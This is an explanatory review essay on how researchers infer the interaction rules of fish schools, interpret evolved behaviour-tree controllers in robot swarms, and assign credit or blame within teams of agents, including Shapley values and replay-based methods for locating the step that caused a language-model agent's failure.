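An unrecorded influence, such as the hawk that makes two birds turn together, causes a worse problem, because a flexible model will fit the movement with an interaction function that describes copying. An experiment that removes the interaction can help distinguish copying from a shared influence. Couture (2026), in the draft paper *Telling coordination from coincidence*, analysed Liu and Burbano's recordings of zebrafish in ordinary light and in infrared light, which zebrafish can't see. In ordinary light, accounting for interaction reduced the error in forecasting the group's movement by 2.3% for pairs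 and 8.9% for groups of three. In infrared light, the reduction fell to zero, the same as for fish recorded alone. This is evidence that the fish influence each other by sight, but it doesn't show which rule they follow.

### Simulating the recovered law

A more demanding check is to run the law as a simulation and see whether it produces the right kind of group:

1. Fit the law to some of the recordings.
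2. Start a simulated group from positions like those in the other recordings.
3. Run it for much longer than the interval used in fitting.
4. Compare group statistics, such as alignment, the distance between neighbours and the time each animal spends at the edge.

Long predictions can reveal errors that short ones miss, because small mistakes accumulate and each agent's mistakes affect its neighbours. In one of Gutleb's three-dimensional tests, the paths predicted by the version limited to single neighbours diverged altogether. De Silva and colleagues tested their model on milling, in which a group circles a common centre. They trained it on ten agents that had not yet begun to mill, then simulated 100 agents for five times as long. The simulated group milled as it should, although individual agents did not always follow the correct paths.

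A law can pass this check and still be wrong about individuals. The model in *Data-Driven Stochastic Modeling of Schooling Fish* (2025), fitted to real schools, closely reproduced how alignment varied and how long fish stayed at the edge. But it treats interactions as an average effect of the school, so it can't show which neighbours a fish responds to.

### Trying the law on living fish

Experimenters can also test an inferred law by programming it into a virtual fish that swims with a real one. Researchers in Toulouse did this with rummy-nose tetras in *Closed-loop real-virtual interactions validate 3D model of social coordination in fish*. According to CBI Toulouse's *Interactions Between Real and Virtual Fish Reveal the Laws of Collective Swimming*, they reconstructed the interaction rules, then tested them in real time between a living fish and a virtual one. The virtual fish responded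 to the real one in one condition and ignored it in another.

The same approach can help identify which neighbours matter. Kang, Escobedo and colleagues argue in *Decoding social integration in schooling fish using closed-loop real-virtual interactions* that recorded tracks alone do not clearly show this, so they placed one real tetra with four virtual ones.

Li and colleagues' earlier virtual-reality work suggested that zebrafish respond to a leader's perceived position, and the team turned this result into a short law. *Reverse engineering the control law for schooling in zebrafish using virtual reality* calls the law BioPD, after the proportional-derivative controllers that engineers use. Such a controller makes corrections based on the distance to a target and how quickly that distance is changing. The researchers linked several arenas so that each real fish could swim with projections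 of the others, according to MIT CSAIL's *In VR school, fish teach robots*. Grigoryan, Romano and colleagues (2026) report in *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* that real fish schooled with a virtual fish controlled by BioPD just as they did with another real fish.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the law was tested with a real fish that could respond to any errors. The result also suggests another explanation for the alignment that Heras and colleagues found, since fish, like locusts, may seem to align when they are only following their neighbours' positions. However, a different law might also produce a virtual fish that real fish accept, so the test would be more informative if rival laws failed it.

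Grigoryan and colleagues tested older rules, including one based on Reynolds's. They analysed experiments in which a live fish swam among four robotic fish that could not react to it, and measured how long the live fish spent in each position relative to the robots. They then replaced the live fish with a simulated one. The older rules matched the observations closely, but only for very specific parameter values, and a small change in those values made them fail completely. This counts against the rules, since real fish vary and still school.

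Their own model adds a term for exploration, which represents the position the fish prefers at each moment. The model matched the observations without such precise tuning, and simulated groups that used it formed schools. But the researchers added the term to fix a failure on these same experiments, so the model still needs to be tested on its predictions of how fish behave in a new experiment.

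## Robot swarms with readable controllers and the people who supervise them

Engineers can inspect the program that each robot in a swarm runs, whereas biologists have to infer the rule that a fish follows. But many engineers have a computer design the program by trial and error in simulation, which often produces a neural network that nobody can read. Some therefore evolve programs in a readable form called a behaviour tree. Their results help show whether someone who understands every robot's program also understands the swarm.

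### How a behaviour tree works

A behaviour tree is a program laid out as a branching diagram of nodes. Game developers use such trees to control characters. The nodes at the tips of the branches either test a condition, such as "is there food here?", or carry out an action, such as "move forward". The nodes above them determine which tips run and in what order. Several times a second, the program sends a signal called a tick to the top node, which passes it down. Each node that receives the tick reports success, failure or "still running". Two types of node do most of the work:

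- A sequence ticks its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that fails. It succeeds only if every branch succeeds.
- A selection ticks its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that succeeds. It fails only if every branch fails.

Both also stop at a branch that is still running.

Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, evolved a tree for 25 kilobots, which are small, cheap robots that move by vibrating. The robots had to collect imaginary food by driving into an outer region and returning to a nest in the middle. The best tree, simplified by hand, was a selection with three branches:

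1. If there is no food here, move forward.
2. Make a series of left turns and forward moves, as long as the food is not getting closer.
3. Turn left.

Outside the food region, the first branch succeeds, so the robot drives straight. Inside the region, the first branch fails and the second turns the robot until it leaves. The robot then drives straight again and will probably cross the nest.

The third branch originally contained another left turn, but only for a robot that had come about 59 mm closer to the nest in half a second. Kilobots move far too slowly for this, so the turn could never happen. A reader can work this out from the tree without running it, which would be much harder with a neural network.

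### Nine robots and a frisbee

In a later experiment, described in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues had nine wheeled robots push a blue frisbee toward one wall of a small arena. Each robot could detect blue in the left, centre or right of its camera's view, obstacles within a few centimetres, its compass direction, and neighbours within half a metre. The score was the frisbee's average speed toward the wall, divided by a robot's top speed.

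The trees evolved on the robots' own computers. Each computer held 256 trees, tested them in simulations of the whole swarm, bred new ones by genetic programming and sent its best tree to the other robots. Every two minutes, each robot loaded the best tree its computer had found so far. The team did 20 runs of 16 minutes each.

By the end, the average score was 0.21 in simulation but only 0.085 in the arena. Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in just two runs and attributed the differences in the others to sampling error. That explanation is too generous, because scores in the arena varied so much that the shortfall would be hard to detect in a single run, but it is clear across all 20. In four of them, the frisbee moved the wrong way on average during the last two minutes.

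The team then analysed a tree from the run that had scored highest in simulation. The real swarm had also done well in that run, with a final score of 0.2. By the end, this tree controlled seven of the nine robots. It had 134 nodes, but an automatic simplifier cut it to nine by removing parts that never ran or made no difference. For example, if one branch of a sequence always fails, the simplifier can delete everything to its right. To check the result, the team ran both versions in simulation and compared every movement.

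After a standard step to avoid collisions, the short tree gives each robot two behaviours:

- **Searching:** if the frisbee is not in the centre of its view, the robot drives in an anticlockwise curve and turns toward the frisbee once it sees it.
- **Pushing:** if the frisbee is in the centre and the robot is facing the target wall, it drives forward. If it is facing the other way, it turns its back on the wall and stops.

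Robots therefore tend to push the frisbee only from the correct side. The pushing behaviour took some effort to understand because the tree expresses it as a formula with weights such as 20.7 and 6.5. The team had to compare the sizes of the terms to see that the compass reading mattered most.

### From one robot to two

A robot pushing the frisbee straight at the wall keeps going straight, but any small error makes it turn farther off course. The frisbee then leaves the centre of its view, and the searching behaviour turns the robot back. In simulation, a lone robot often failed to turn back far enough and could end up pushing the frisbee in a circle. Two robots side by side, kept apart by collision avoidance, pushed the frisbee fairly steadily toward the wall. When the frisbee veered to one side, one robot spent more time searching and less time pushing, which steered the frisbee back.

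The tree contains no instruction for working with a partner. Jones and colleagues discovered the teamwork by simulating one robot and then two, and explained it by watching which behaviour each robot was using. When they tried swarms of different sizes, performance rose faster than the number of robots until there were seven.

The readable tree still helped, because it gave the team only two behaviours to watch. They also used what they had learned to edit the tree, which improved overall performance by about 10%. A successful edit is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description. However, the team had also designed the tree's building blocks, so an outsider might find it harder to understand.

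Alan Winfield, one of the team, said the system's "decision making process is understandable by humans", according to Robohub. This is true of each robot's decisions, but the earlier kilobot paper noted that understanding an evolved tree does not make it possible to predict what the robots will do together.

Engineers can make behavior trees easier to read by limiting the actions and conditions available to them. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) describes a swarm of 20 robots whose trees could use only six of each. This makes each robot's program simpler, but the robots can still interact in ways that don't appear in the program.

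### Mapping what one program can do

Another approach is to run a program under many conditions and record what the swarm does. Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, borrowed the idea of a phase diagram, which chemists use to show whether water is ice, liquid or vapour at each temperature and pressure. They studied two programs that are even simpler than the frisbee tree. Each robot has one sensor, which detects whether any other robot is in a cone-shaped area ahead:

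| Pattern the program can produce | If another robot is ahead | If no robot is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Milling (a rotating circle) | Drive forward, turning one way | Drive forward, turning the other way |
| Diffusion (even spacing) | Reverse | Turn on the spot |

Vega and colleagues needed a numerical test for each pattern. They counted a group as milling if the robots kept moving at their set speed and the farthest robot from the group's centre was less than 1% farther away than the nearest. They simulated each combination of settings ten times and coloured a map by how often the pattern appeared.

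Depending on the settings, the milling program could produce a stable circle, a misshapen ring, a clump of colliding robots or several separate groups. When only the number of robots and the width of their view varied, milling appeared in a narrow range of combinations. Diffusion was less sensitive to the settings and occurred at every speed and turning rate tested.

The researchers then chose settings from the maps for real robots. A group of six milled and a group of eight spread out evenly, as predicted. The map predicted that seven robots would mill too, but their circle gradually broke apart after forming. The simulation had evidently left out some imperfection of the real robots.

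Such a map would help someone decide whether to go ahead when one robot fails to start, but it does not explain why the milling band is narrow. Each map also varies only two settings, so the pattern may appear under conditions that nobody has tried.

### Measuring whether two swarms behave alike

These maps depend on the thresholds that define each pattern, and the researchers chose those by judging what an observer would recognise. Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, found that the choice of measurements can produce absurd results. They simulated six behaviours, including Reynolds's flocking, Vicsek's flocking, aggregation (gathering together) and dispersion (spreading out). They then compared the behaviours using four sets of features and four measures of similarity. The two kinds of flocking should come out as similar, and aggregation and dispersion as different, but some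 combinations gave the opposite result:

| Features | Measure | Two kinds of flocking | Aggregation and dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight properties of the group, such as its radius | Cosine similarity (1 means identical) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Each agent's position and velocity | Combined state count (0 means identical) | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Cosine similarity treats each list of features as an arrow and compares their directions. The combined state count sorts each feature into low, medium or high and compares how often each combination occurs. When Jesus and Kuckling used this count with the eight group properties, it clearly separated flocking from aggregation. A set of features can therefore work with one measure and fail with another.

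They also trained a program to identify the six behaviours. With the best features, it was right 49% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Each sample lasted only half a second, so some errors are unsurprising.

The choice of similarity measure matters for readable controllers because researchers have used the eight group properties to evolve behaviour trees that imitate an observed swarm. A poor measure could reward a tree that scatters the robots when the original swarm gathered.

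### Whether emergence depends on the observer

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that emergence itself is subjective. They imagine six dots moving around a circle, evenly spaced. The dots could be:

- parts of one rigid wheel, which involves no emergence;
- separate objects that outside forces carry around, which they call nominal emergence;
- robots running the one-sensor milling program, which they call weak emergence;
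- robots programmed to circle a target and keep their spacing, which they also call weak emergence.

The dots follow identical paths in all four cases, so nobody can tell the cases apart by the paths alone. Two observers who know different things about the dots may disagree about whether the circle is emergent.

This shows that an observer can lack the information to classify a system, but it does not make the classification subjective. Vega and Nowzari's own definition of weak emergence requires each agent's movement to depend on the other agents, which is a fact about the agents even if no one knows it. An intervention could reveal this dependence, as with the two birds that turn together. Holding one dot still would stop a rigid wheel, leave separately carried objects moving, and make robots that respond to one another change course. Removing the target would then help to distinguish the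 two kinds of robot.

Their argument is stronger when applied to the pattern, because people have to decide how round a circle must be to count as milling, and different thresholds suit different purposes.

### Why people look for a leader

People also bring their own expectations to a swarm. In the 1990s, the education researchers Mitchel Resnick and Uri Wilensky studied students who built simulations of traffic, animals and other groups. Two high-school students expected a traffic jam to need a specific cause, such as an accident or a police radar trap, and were surprised when jams formed without one. Resnick called the habit of assuming a leader or a central cause the "centralized mindset". The researchers observed a few learners closely and did not measure how common the mistake is.

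In 2012, the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues proposed that people tend to understand a process as a story, in which one event leads to the next and someone or something drives the action. This works for the circulation of blood but not for ink spreading through water, which results from the random motion of all the molecules. Chi and colleagues taught students about emergent processes in general, which helped them learn about diffusion. The result suggests that people can learn to reason about emergence, although supervising robots in an emergency is a very different task from understanding diffusion in a classroom.

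### What swarm experts want explained

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 people who had worked in swarm robotics for at least a year. The online questionnaire described a swarm of drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario the swarm suddenly stopped, and in another it failed to find everyone. The experts suggested explanations for each failure and wrote questions they would ask to investigate it. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each appeared:

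| Category | Example of a question | Explanations | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | How many robots detected the survivor? | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | Is the route free of collisions? | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | Are the robots' records synchronised? | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | What are the limits of the sensors? | 16 | 5 |
| Scheduling | Why did this group get this task? | 14 | 8 |
| Architecture and design | Why is the swarm this size? | 5 | 6 |

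Only 11 of the 157 entries fall under architecture and design, the category closest to the robots' program. Most of the others concern what was happening at the time, such as where the robots were and whether they agreed. A behaviour tree lists the conditions a robot checks, but an operator would also need a record of which conditions held. The exact counts depend on the two invented failures, which had no correct explanation. The respondents were also mostly researchers, whose questions may differ from those of emergency workers.

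The experts also said that reading an explanation takes time an operator may not have, and that larger swarms produce more irrelevant detail. They added that if robots lose contact, an explanation may describe a situation that has already changed.

Naiseh and colleagues mention two earlier user studies. In one, 100 participants preferred different displays of the swarm for different tasks. The other compared full explanations from every robot, a filtered selection of those explanations, and no explanation. Participants preferred the filtered selection, which also increased their trust and understanding.

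### Systems that explain themselves

Because an operator in the middle of a rescue has no time to study a program, some researchers want the system to produce explanations as it runs. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found 24 that fit their definition of this ability. They require an explanation to connect a system's behaviour to the reasons for it, so a ranking of important inputs does not qualify. They propose six levels:

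| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Give no explanation |
| 1 | Make an explanation available while it runs |
| 2 | Detect behaviour that needs explaining, and explain it unprompted |
| 3 | Adapt explanations to different audiences |
| 4 | Adapt to individual needs and answer follow-up questions |
| 5 | Explain all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour |

Eleven of the 24 studies describe concepts that nobody has fully built. Of the other 13, eight reach Level 1 and five reach Level 2. One expert in the xSwarm survey wanted to know what would happen if a group of robots took a different task, which is a Level 5 question.

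One of the Level 2 systems explains the behaviour of a smart home. Separate components explain different parts of the house, and a central component combines their explanations. A robot swarm could be explained in a similar way, but the central component would need up-to-date information from every robot, sent over the same connections that the experts expect to fail.

*Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to give different people different amounts of detail about programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. A tool records what an agent does and translates the technical log into simpler sentences. A developer might read that the program removed one belief and added another, while a designer reads "I update the belief", followed by the old and new versions. A third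 level, for ordinary users, would describe events in terms of the task.

*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that so far covers only the levels for developers and designers and explains agents one at a time. For a swarm, it would explain each robot more clearly but not how the robots affect one another. Its translation into a simpler account also differs from a causal abstraction, because it doesn't require checking that the simpler account predicts the effects of an intervention.

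User testing is limited across the field. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for judging explanations, and many researchers prefer automatic scores because studies with people are slow and expensive. Those who do recruit users typically have them complete a task with and without explanations, then measure their performance or ask whether the explanations helped.

Asking people to predict a swarm's behaviour would better test whether they understand it. Researchers could show them the nine-node frisbee tree and ask what one robot will do, then what two will do together. Someone who finds the tree clear might correctly predict what one robot will do but not that two robots can keep the frisbee on course.

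## Teams of AI agents and the question of who caused the result

In the frisbee experiment, two robots could keep the frisbee on course where a lone robot often failed, so it makes little sense to credit the success to either one. People who build teams of AI agents still need to divide credit and blame, because they have to decide which agent to fix. The problem also arises in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together by trial and error. If all the agents receive the same reward, the reward does not show which of them earned it.

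### Replacing one agent

A simple way to measure an agent's contribution is to replace the agent and see what changes:

1. Run the team and record the outcome, such as its total reward.
2. Replace one agent with a baseline, such as an agent that acts at random or does nothing.
3. Run the team again and let the other agents respond as they normally would.
4. Subtract the second outcome from the first.

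Let Y(S) be the outcome when the agents in group S act normally and baselines replace everyone else. In a team N, agent i then gets the score

replacement score = Y(N) − Y(N without i)

The score depends on the baseline. A goalkeeper looks far more valuable in comparison with an empty goal than with an average substitute.

Scoring each agent by how much the outcome changes when a baseline agent replaces it also gives odd results when agents depend on one another. Suppose robots A and B push a crate that is too heavy for either alone. Success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and a baseline robot does nothing. Replacing either robot turns success into failure, so each scores 1, although there was only one success to share. Now suppose both robots carry the same message and one delivery is enough. Replacing either robot changes nothing, so each scores 0, although the message would not have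 arrived if both had been replaced.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the outcome exactly. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the outcome when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all the possible orders of joining:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [Y(S with i) − Y(S)]

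Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the number of agents in group S, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain agent i, including the empty group. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 and 0! = 1. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before agent i.

With two agents, A joins first in half the orders and second in the other half:

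φ for A = ½ × [Y(A) − Y(neither)] + ½ × [Y(both) − Y(B)]

For the crate, this is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. For the message, it is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. Robot B gets the same value as A in both cases.

| | Crate: both robots needed | Message: either robot enough |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with neither robot | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome with one robot | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome with both robots | 1 | 1 |
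| Replacement score of each robot | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each robot | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction: Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither) | 1 | −1 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the team's outcome and the outcome with baselines alone. Agents that contribute equally get equal values, and an agent that never changes the outcome gets 0. These properties are good for sharing a payment, but the value is ½ in both teams, so it doesn't show whether a team can do without one of its robots. The replacement scores show this, and so does the interaction in the last row, which is positive when the robots need each other and negative when they duplicate each other.

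Calculating exact Shapley values soon takes a lot of computation because each extra agent doubles the number of groups. A team of ten has 1,024 groups, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample.

### Checking a synergy score

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines replacement scores, Shapley values and several measures of synergy in one program. The paper is a small, single-author preprint, useful here mainly for showing why such scores need checking. The program fits a structural causal model to records of a team and uses it to simulate replacing agents with random ones. It then outputs conclusions in plain English, for instance that two agents show "positive synergy (cooperation)".

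Weinberg tried the program on four simulated tasks, with two or three agents in each and 90 episodes in total. The program is meant for trained agents, but the agents in these tasks followed greedy rules with adjustable levels of skill.

| Task | Agents | Episodes | Average outcome | Shapley values | Synergy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld (reach goals together) | 2 | 25 | 7.688 | 4.867, 5.333 | −0.099 |
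| CoopNav (cover landmarks without colliding) | 3 | 20 | −73.435 | −6.604, −9.411, −10.461 | 0.461 |
| PredatorPrey (catch prey) | 2 | 20 | 0.000 | −8.333, 3.333 | −1.000 |
| Traffic (control traffic lights) | 3 | 25 | −4.530 | −1.081, −0.543, −0.711 | 0.335 |

For each pair of agents, the program calculates a synergy score from their replacement scores:

pairwise synergy = Y(N) − Y(N without i and j) − score of i − score of j

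Weinberg interprets a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. For the crate, where both robots are essential, the formula gives 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. For the message, where one robot is redundant, it gives 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = +1. The labels are therefore reversed. Using Shapley values in the formula would not help, because the result for a team of two would always be 0.

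The synergy index, which describes the whole team, has a different fault. Let T be the total of the solo outcomes, each obtained with one agent acting normally and random agents in the other places. The index is

synergy index = [Y(N) − T] ÷ (the larger of Y(N) and T)

When the outcomes are penalties, the divisor is negative and reverses the sign. In CoopNav, the team's outcome was −73.435 and the index was 0.461. With a negative team outcome, the index can be positive only if T is also negative and larger than Y(N), so the divisor must be T:

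(−73.435 − T) ÷ T = 0.461

T = −73.435 ÷ 1.461 ≈ −50.3

The team therefore did about 23 points worse than the solo total, but Weinberg describes it as performing 46% better. The same calculation for Traffic gives a solo total of about −3.4, which is also better than the team's −4.5. Both results follow from the paper's equations and tables if Weinberg calculated the index from the average outcomes.

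Correcting the sign would still leave a problem, because the solo total counts the baseline once for every agent. If a team of three scores −30 whatever its members do, the solo total is −90 and the index is 60 ÷ −30 = −2, which suggests severe interference even though the agents have no effect. Subtracting the baseline outcome from every term first would avoid this.

The GridWorld results also conflict. Weinberg reports that replacing one agent lowered the outcome to 2.82 and replacing the other lowered it to 2.36. In a team of two, these are the solo outcomes, and they add up to 5.18, so the index should be (7.69 − 5.18) ÷ 7.69, or about 0.33, but the table has −0.099.

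Seven of the ten agents have negative Shapley values, meaning that they did worse than random replacements on average across the possible groups. Weinberg acknowledges this and blames the greedy rules, but also writes that all the Traffic agents contributed positively, which the table contradicts. To save time, the program estimated the Shapley values from 12 or 15 sampled groups, although a team of two has only four possible groups and a team of three has only eight. Anyone designing a synergy score could catch most of these errors by testing the score on cases with known answers, such as the crate and the message.

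### Effects that pass through other agents

Replacing an agent changes everything it does, but after a failure people usually ask about one decision. The effect of that decision may depend on how the other agents respond. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) study this with a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them.

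Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies, but would probably have lived if the AI had recommended E. This could be because E is the better treatment, or because E is so obviously wrong that the clinician would have stepped in and chosen something good. The AI's choice has the same total effect in both cases, but in the second the clinician would deserve the credit for the patient's survival.

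To separate the two, the researchers compare three versions of the episode:

1. In the actual version, the AI recommends C.
2. In the changed version, it recommends E and everyone responds naturally.
3. In the mixed version, it still recommends C, but the clinician acts as in the changed version. The AI's later actions stay as they actually were.

The difference between the mixed and actual versions is the effect through the clinician, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call an agent-specific effect.

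Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extended this to divide a decision's total effect into parts. In their example, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. They estimate that overriding the AI with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) would have given an 82% chance of success. They also estimate that the chance would have been 37.4% if the patient had still received ventilation at step 10 but the AI and the clinician had both acted afterwards as if the treatment had changed. Later decisions therefore account for 37.4 of the 82 percentage points, and the direct change in the patient's condition accounts for the other 44.6.

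The researchers used Shapley values to divide the 37.4 points between the AI and the clinician:

| How the change at step 10 affects the outcome | Percentage points | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through the patient's condition | 44.6 | 54.4% |
| Through the AI's later actions | 21.7 | 26.5% |
| Through the clinician's later actions | 15.7 | 19.1% |

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have been expected to predict the AI's responses should receive 73.5% of the blame, a figure that leaves out the AI's row. This is more informative than holding the clinician responsible for all 82 points. But the percentage's accuracy depends on a judgement about what the clinician could foresee, which the calculation does not supply.

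Using Shapley values to divide the effect of the later decisions also brings back the problem of the crate and the message. Equal shares could mean that both the AI and the clinician had to respond differently, or that a different response from either would have been enough. Measuring each effect separately would distinguish these cases, but the separate effects do not add up to the combined effect, and in the simulations the gap was as large as 95%.

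Like most counterfactual claims, these estimates need an extra assumption, which the researchers call noise monotonicity. They assume that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that more "luck" never moves the variable down the order, whatever values its causes take. They prove that for any system of the kind they study, some model with this property matches it, so no one can refute the assumption from ordinary records. In a simulation of six agents moving through a network, deliberately using a wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate.

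The sepsis results make sense in one respect. As the simulated clinician trusts the AI more and overrides it less, a smaller share of the effect passes through the clinician's later actions, and that share reaches zero when trust is complete. The method has not been tested with real patients and doctors, which would be a harder test.

### Naming the mistake in a failed run

Language-model agents can also work in teams and send one another messages. One agent might plan, another search the web and a third write code. When the final answer is wrong, the developer would like a program to find the mistake in the log, which may run to dozens of steps.

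Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, made identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure a standard test. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), its two parts contain 126 failed runs from one system and 58 from another, each labelled with one responsible agent and one decisive step. The best of the first methods tried on it identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. *AgenTracer* describes a small model, trained on failures labelled by rerunning them or by inserting faults, that beat much larger models of 2025 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

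These scores assume that the labels are correct, and there is now good reason to doubt that. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the three main model judges picked the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, and two human annotators agreed in 15 of 30. The researchers also restarted runs from different points to measure how the chance of success changed. The chance did not drop at nine of the twelve tested steps that a model had blamed, or at five of the ten that a human had blamed.

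A program can also score well at locating failures without analysing the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always blaming the last step gave the correct answer for 88% of failures in one set of airline tasks and 96% in one set of retail tasks. Many of these agents failed by leaving something out, and the labels place an omission at the end of the run.

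*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a failure often has several plausible explanations, and that earlier benchmarks underestimated how well language models can attribute failures because the benchmarks accepted only one explanation. The paper is probably right about the low scores, but accepting more answers does not show which of them identify a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a person or model that only reads a log cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

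One solution is to create failures with known causes. *Who&When Pro* replayed the first part of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, from both single agents and teams. The labels are much more reliable than a reader's opinion, because the inserted error did change the outcome. However, a method that finds inserted errors may be worse at finding mistakes that agents make on their own.

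### Rerunning the task with one step corrected

For natural failures, the most direct test is to correct the suspected step and see whether the agent now succeeds. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this to compare 13 recent models as diagnosers. The failures came from single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds, but the procedure would be the same for a team:

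1. Show the diagnosing model the whole failed run and ask it for one step to change and one replacement action.
2. Restore the shop to its exact state before that step.
3. Carry out the replacement action, then let the original agent continue by itself. Do this five times.
4. Restore the same state and repeat the agent's original action instead, also five times.
5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

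The fourth step is a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. Language-model agents vary from run to run, so some succeed on a second attempt without any help. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the agents' own actions, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

The models were tested on 62 failures that agents had repeated. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. The evidence is clearer that blaming the last step no longer works. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose which step to change, but 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

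In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it. The final check found that the email was missing or incomplete. The models proposed four kinds of correction:

| Correction | Models that chose it | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
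| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
| Change the refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

Five attempts are too few to measure the success rates precisely, but changing the email and changing the first order lookup both seem to have helped. A benchmark that accepts only one step as the correct answer would have marked one of them wrong. Changing the refund, only one step before the email, apparently made things worse.

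Canale and Soulis also re-ranked the models, counting the step most often chosen by the other models as the correct answer. GPT-6 Astra came first in this ranking but eighth at repairing the failures. Explaining a failure afterwards can be easier than preventing it. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to watch the same runs as they happened and decide when to step in, its score fell from 45.2 to 30.6. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

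Some methods set a lower standard for calling a step responsible. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several replacements for a step, and the step counts as a cause if at least one of them leads to success. A step can therefore count as a cause by chance. If an agent has a 20% chance of recovering on any attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even if the replacements do nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts when a step is sampled again, so it doesn't rely on a single success. It uses Shapley values for steps that interact. However, the paper validates the method only on artificial examples.

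The answer also depends on which model finishes the task. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) chose corrections for a small language model in simulated household tasks by rerunning either the small model itself or a larger one from the same family. Using the larger model reduced the small model's chance of success by 25 percentage points. In one failed run, the small model's best correction was to go to the fridge at the first step. The larger model gained nothing from this correction because it could already succeed from that point, and it benefited most from going to the fridge at step 20.

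The effect of one agent's error must depend on the rest of the team. An early error may ruin the result if no other agent checks it, but make no difference if a careful agent would catch it. A claim that one agent caused a failure therefore applies only to that agent in that team, and it may stop being true when the developer upgrades one of the others.

A rerun is also misleading if it does not restore the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with saved copies of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out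 the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

The task had the same final result in all these runs, so a developer who looked only at success or failure would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of a measured check of this kind for any of the rerunning methods they reviewed. Canale and Soulis, whose benchmark was not in that review, used an environment without randomness and confirmed that each replay reproduced every earlier observation exactly. Developers who use a language model over the internet may be unable to reproduce its replies, in which case they have to compare success rates over many reruns.

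### Failures with several causes

Correcting one step at a time has the same weakness as replacing one agent at a time. Suppose that one agent in a team gives the wrong price for a product, another gives the wrong delivery date, and a third puts both in a letter to a customer. Either error is enough to spoil the letter, so the developer has to correct both. A method that changes only one step at a time does not identify either error as a cause.

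Suppose that one agent gives the wrong price and another, whose job is to check prices, approves it. Both mistakes were necessary for the failure, so correcting either one would fix the letter. Each correction therefore gets full credit for the repair, and there is no fact about which mistake was decisive. The developer can fix whichever is easier.

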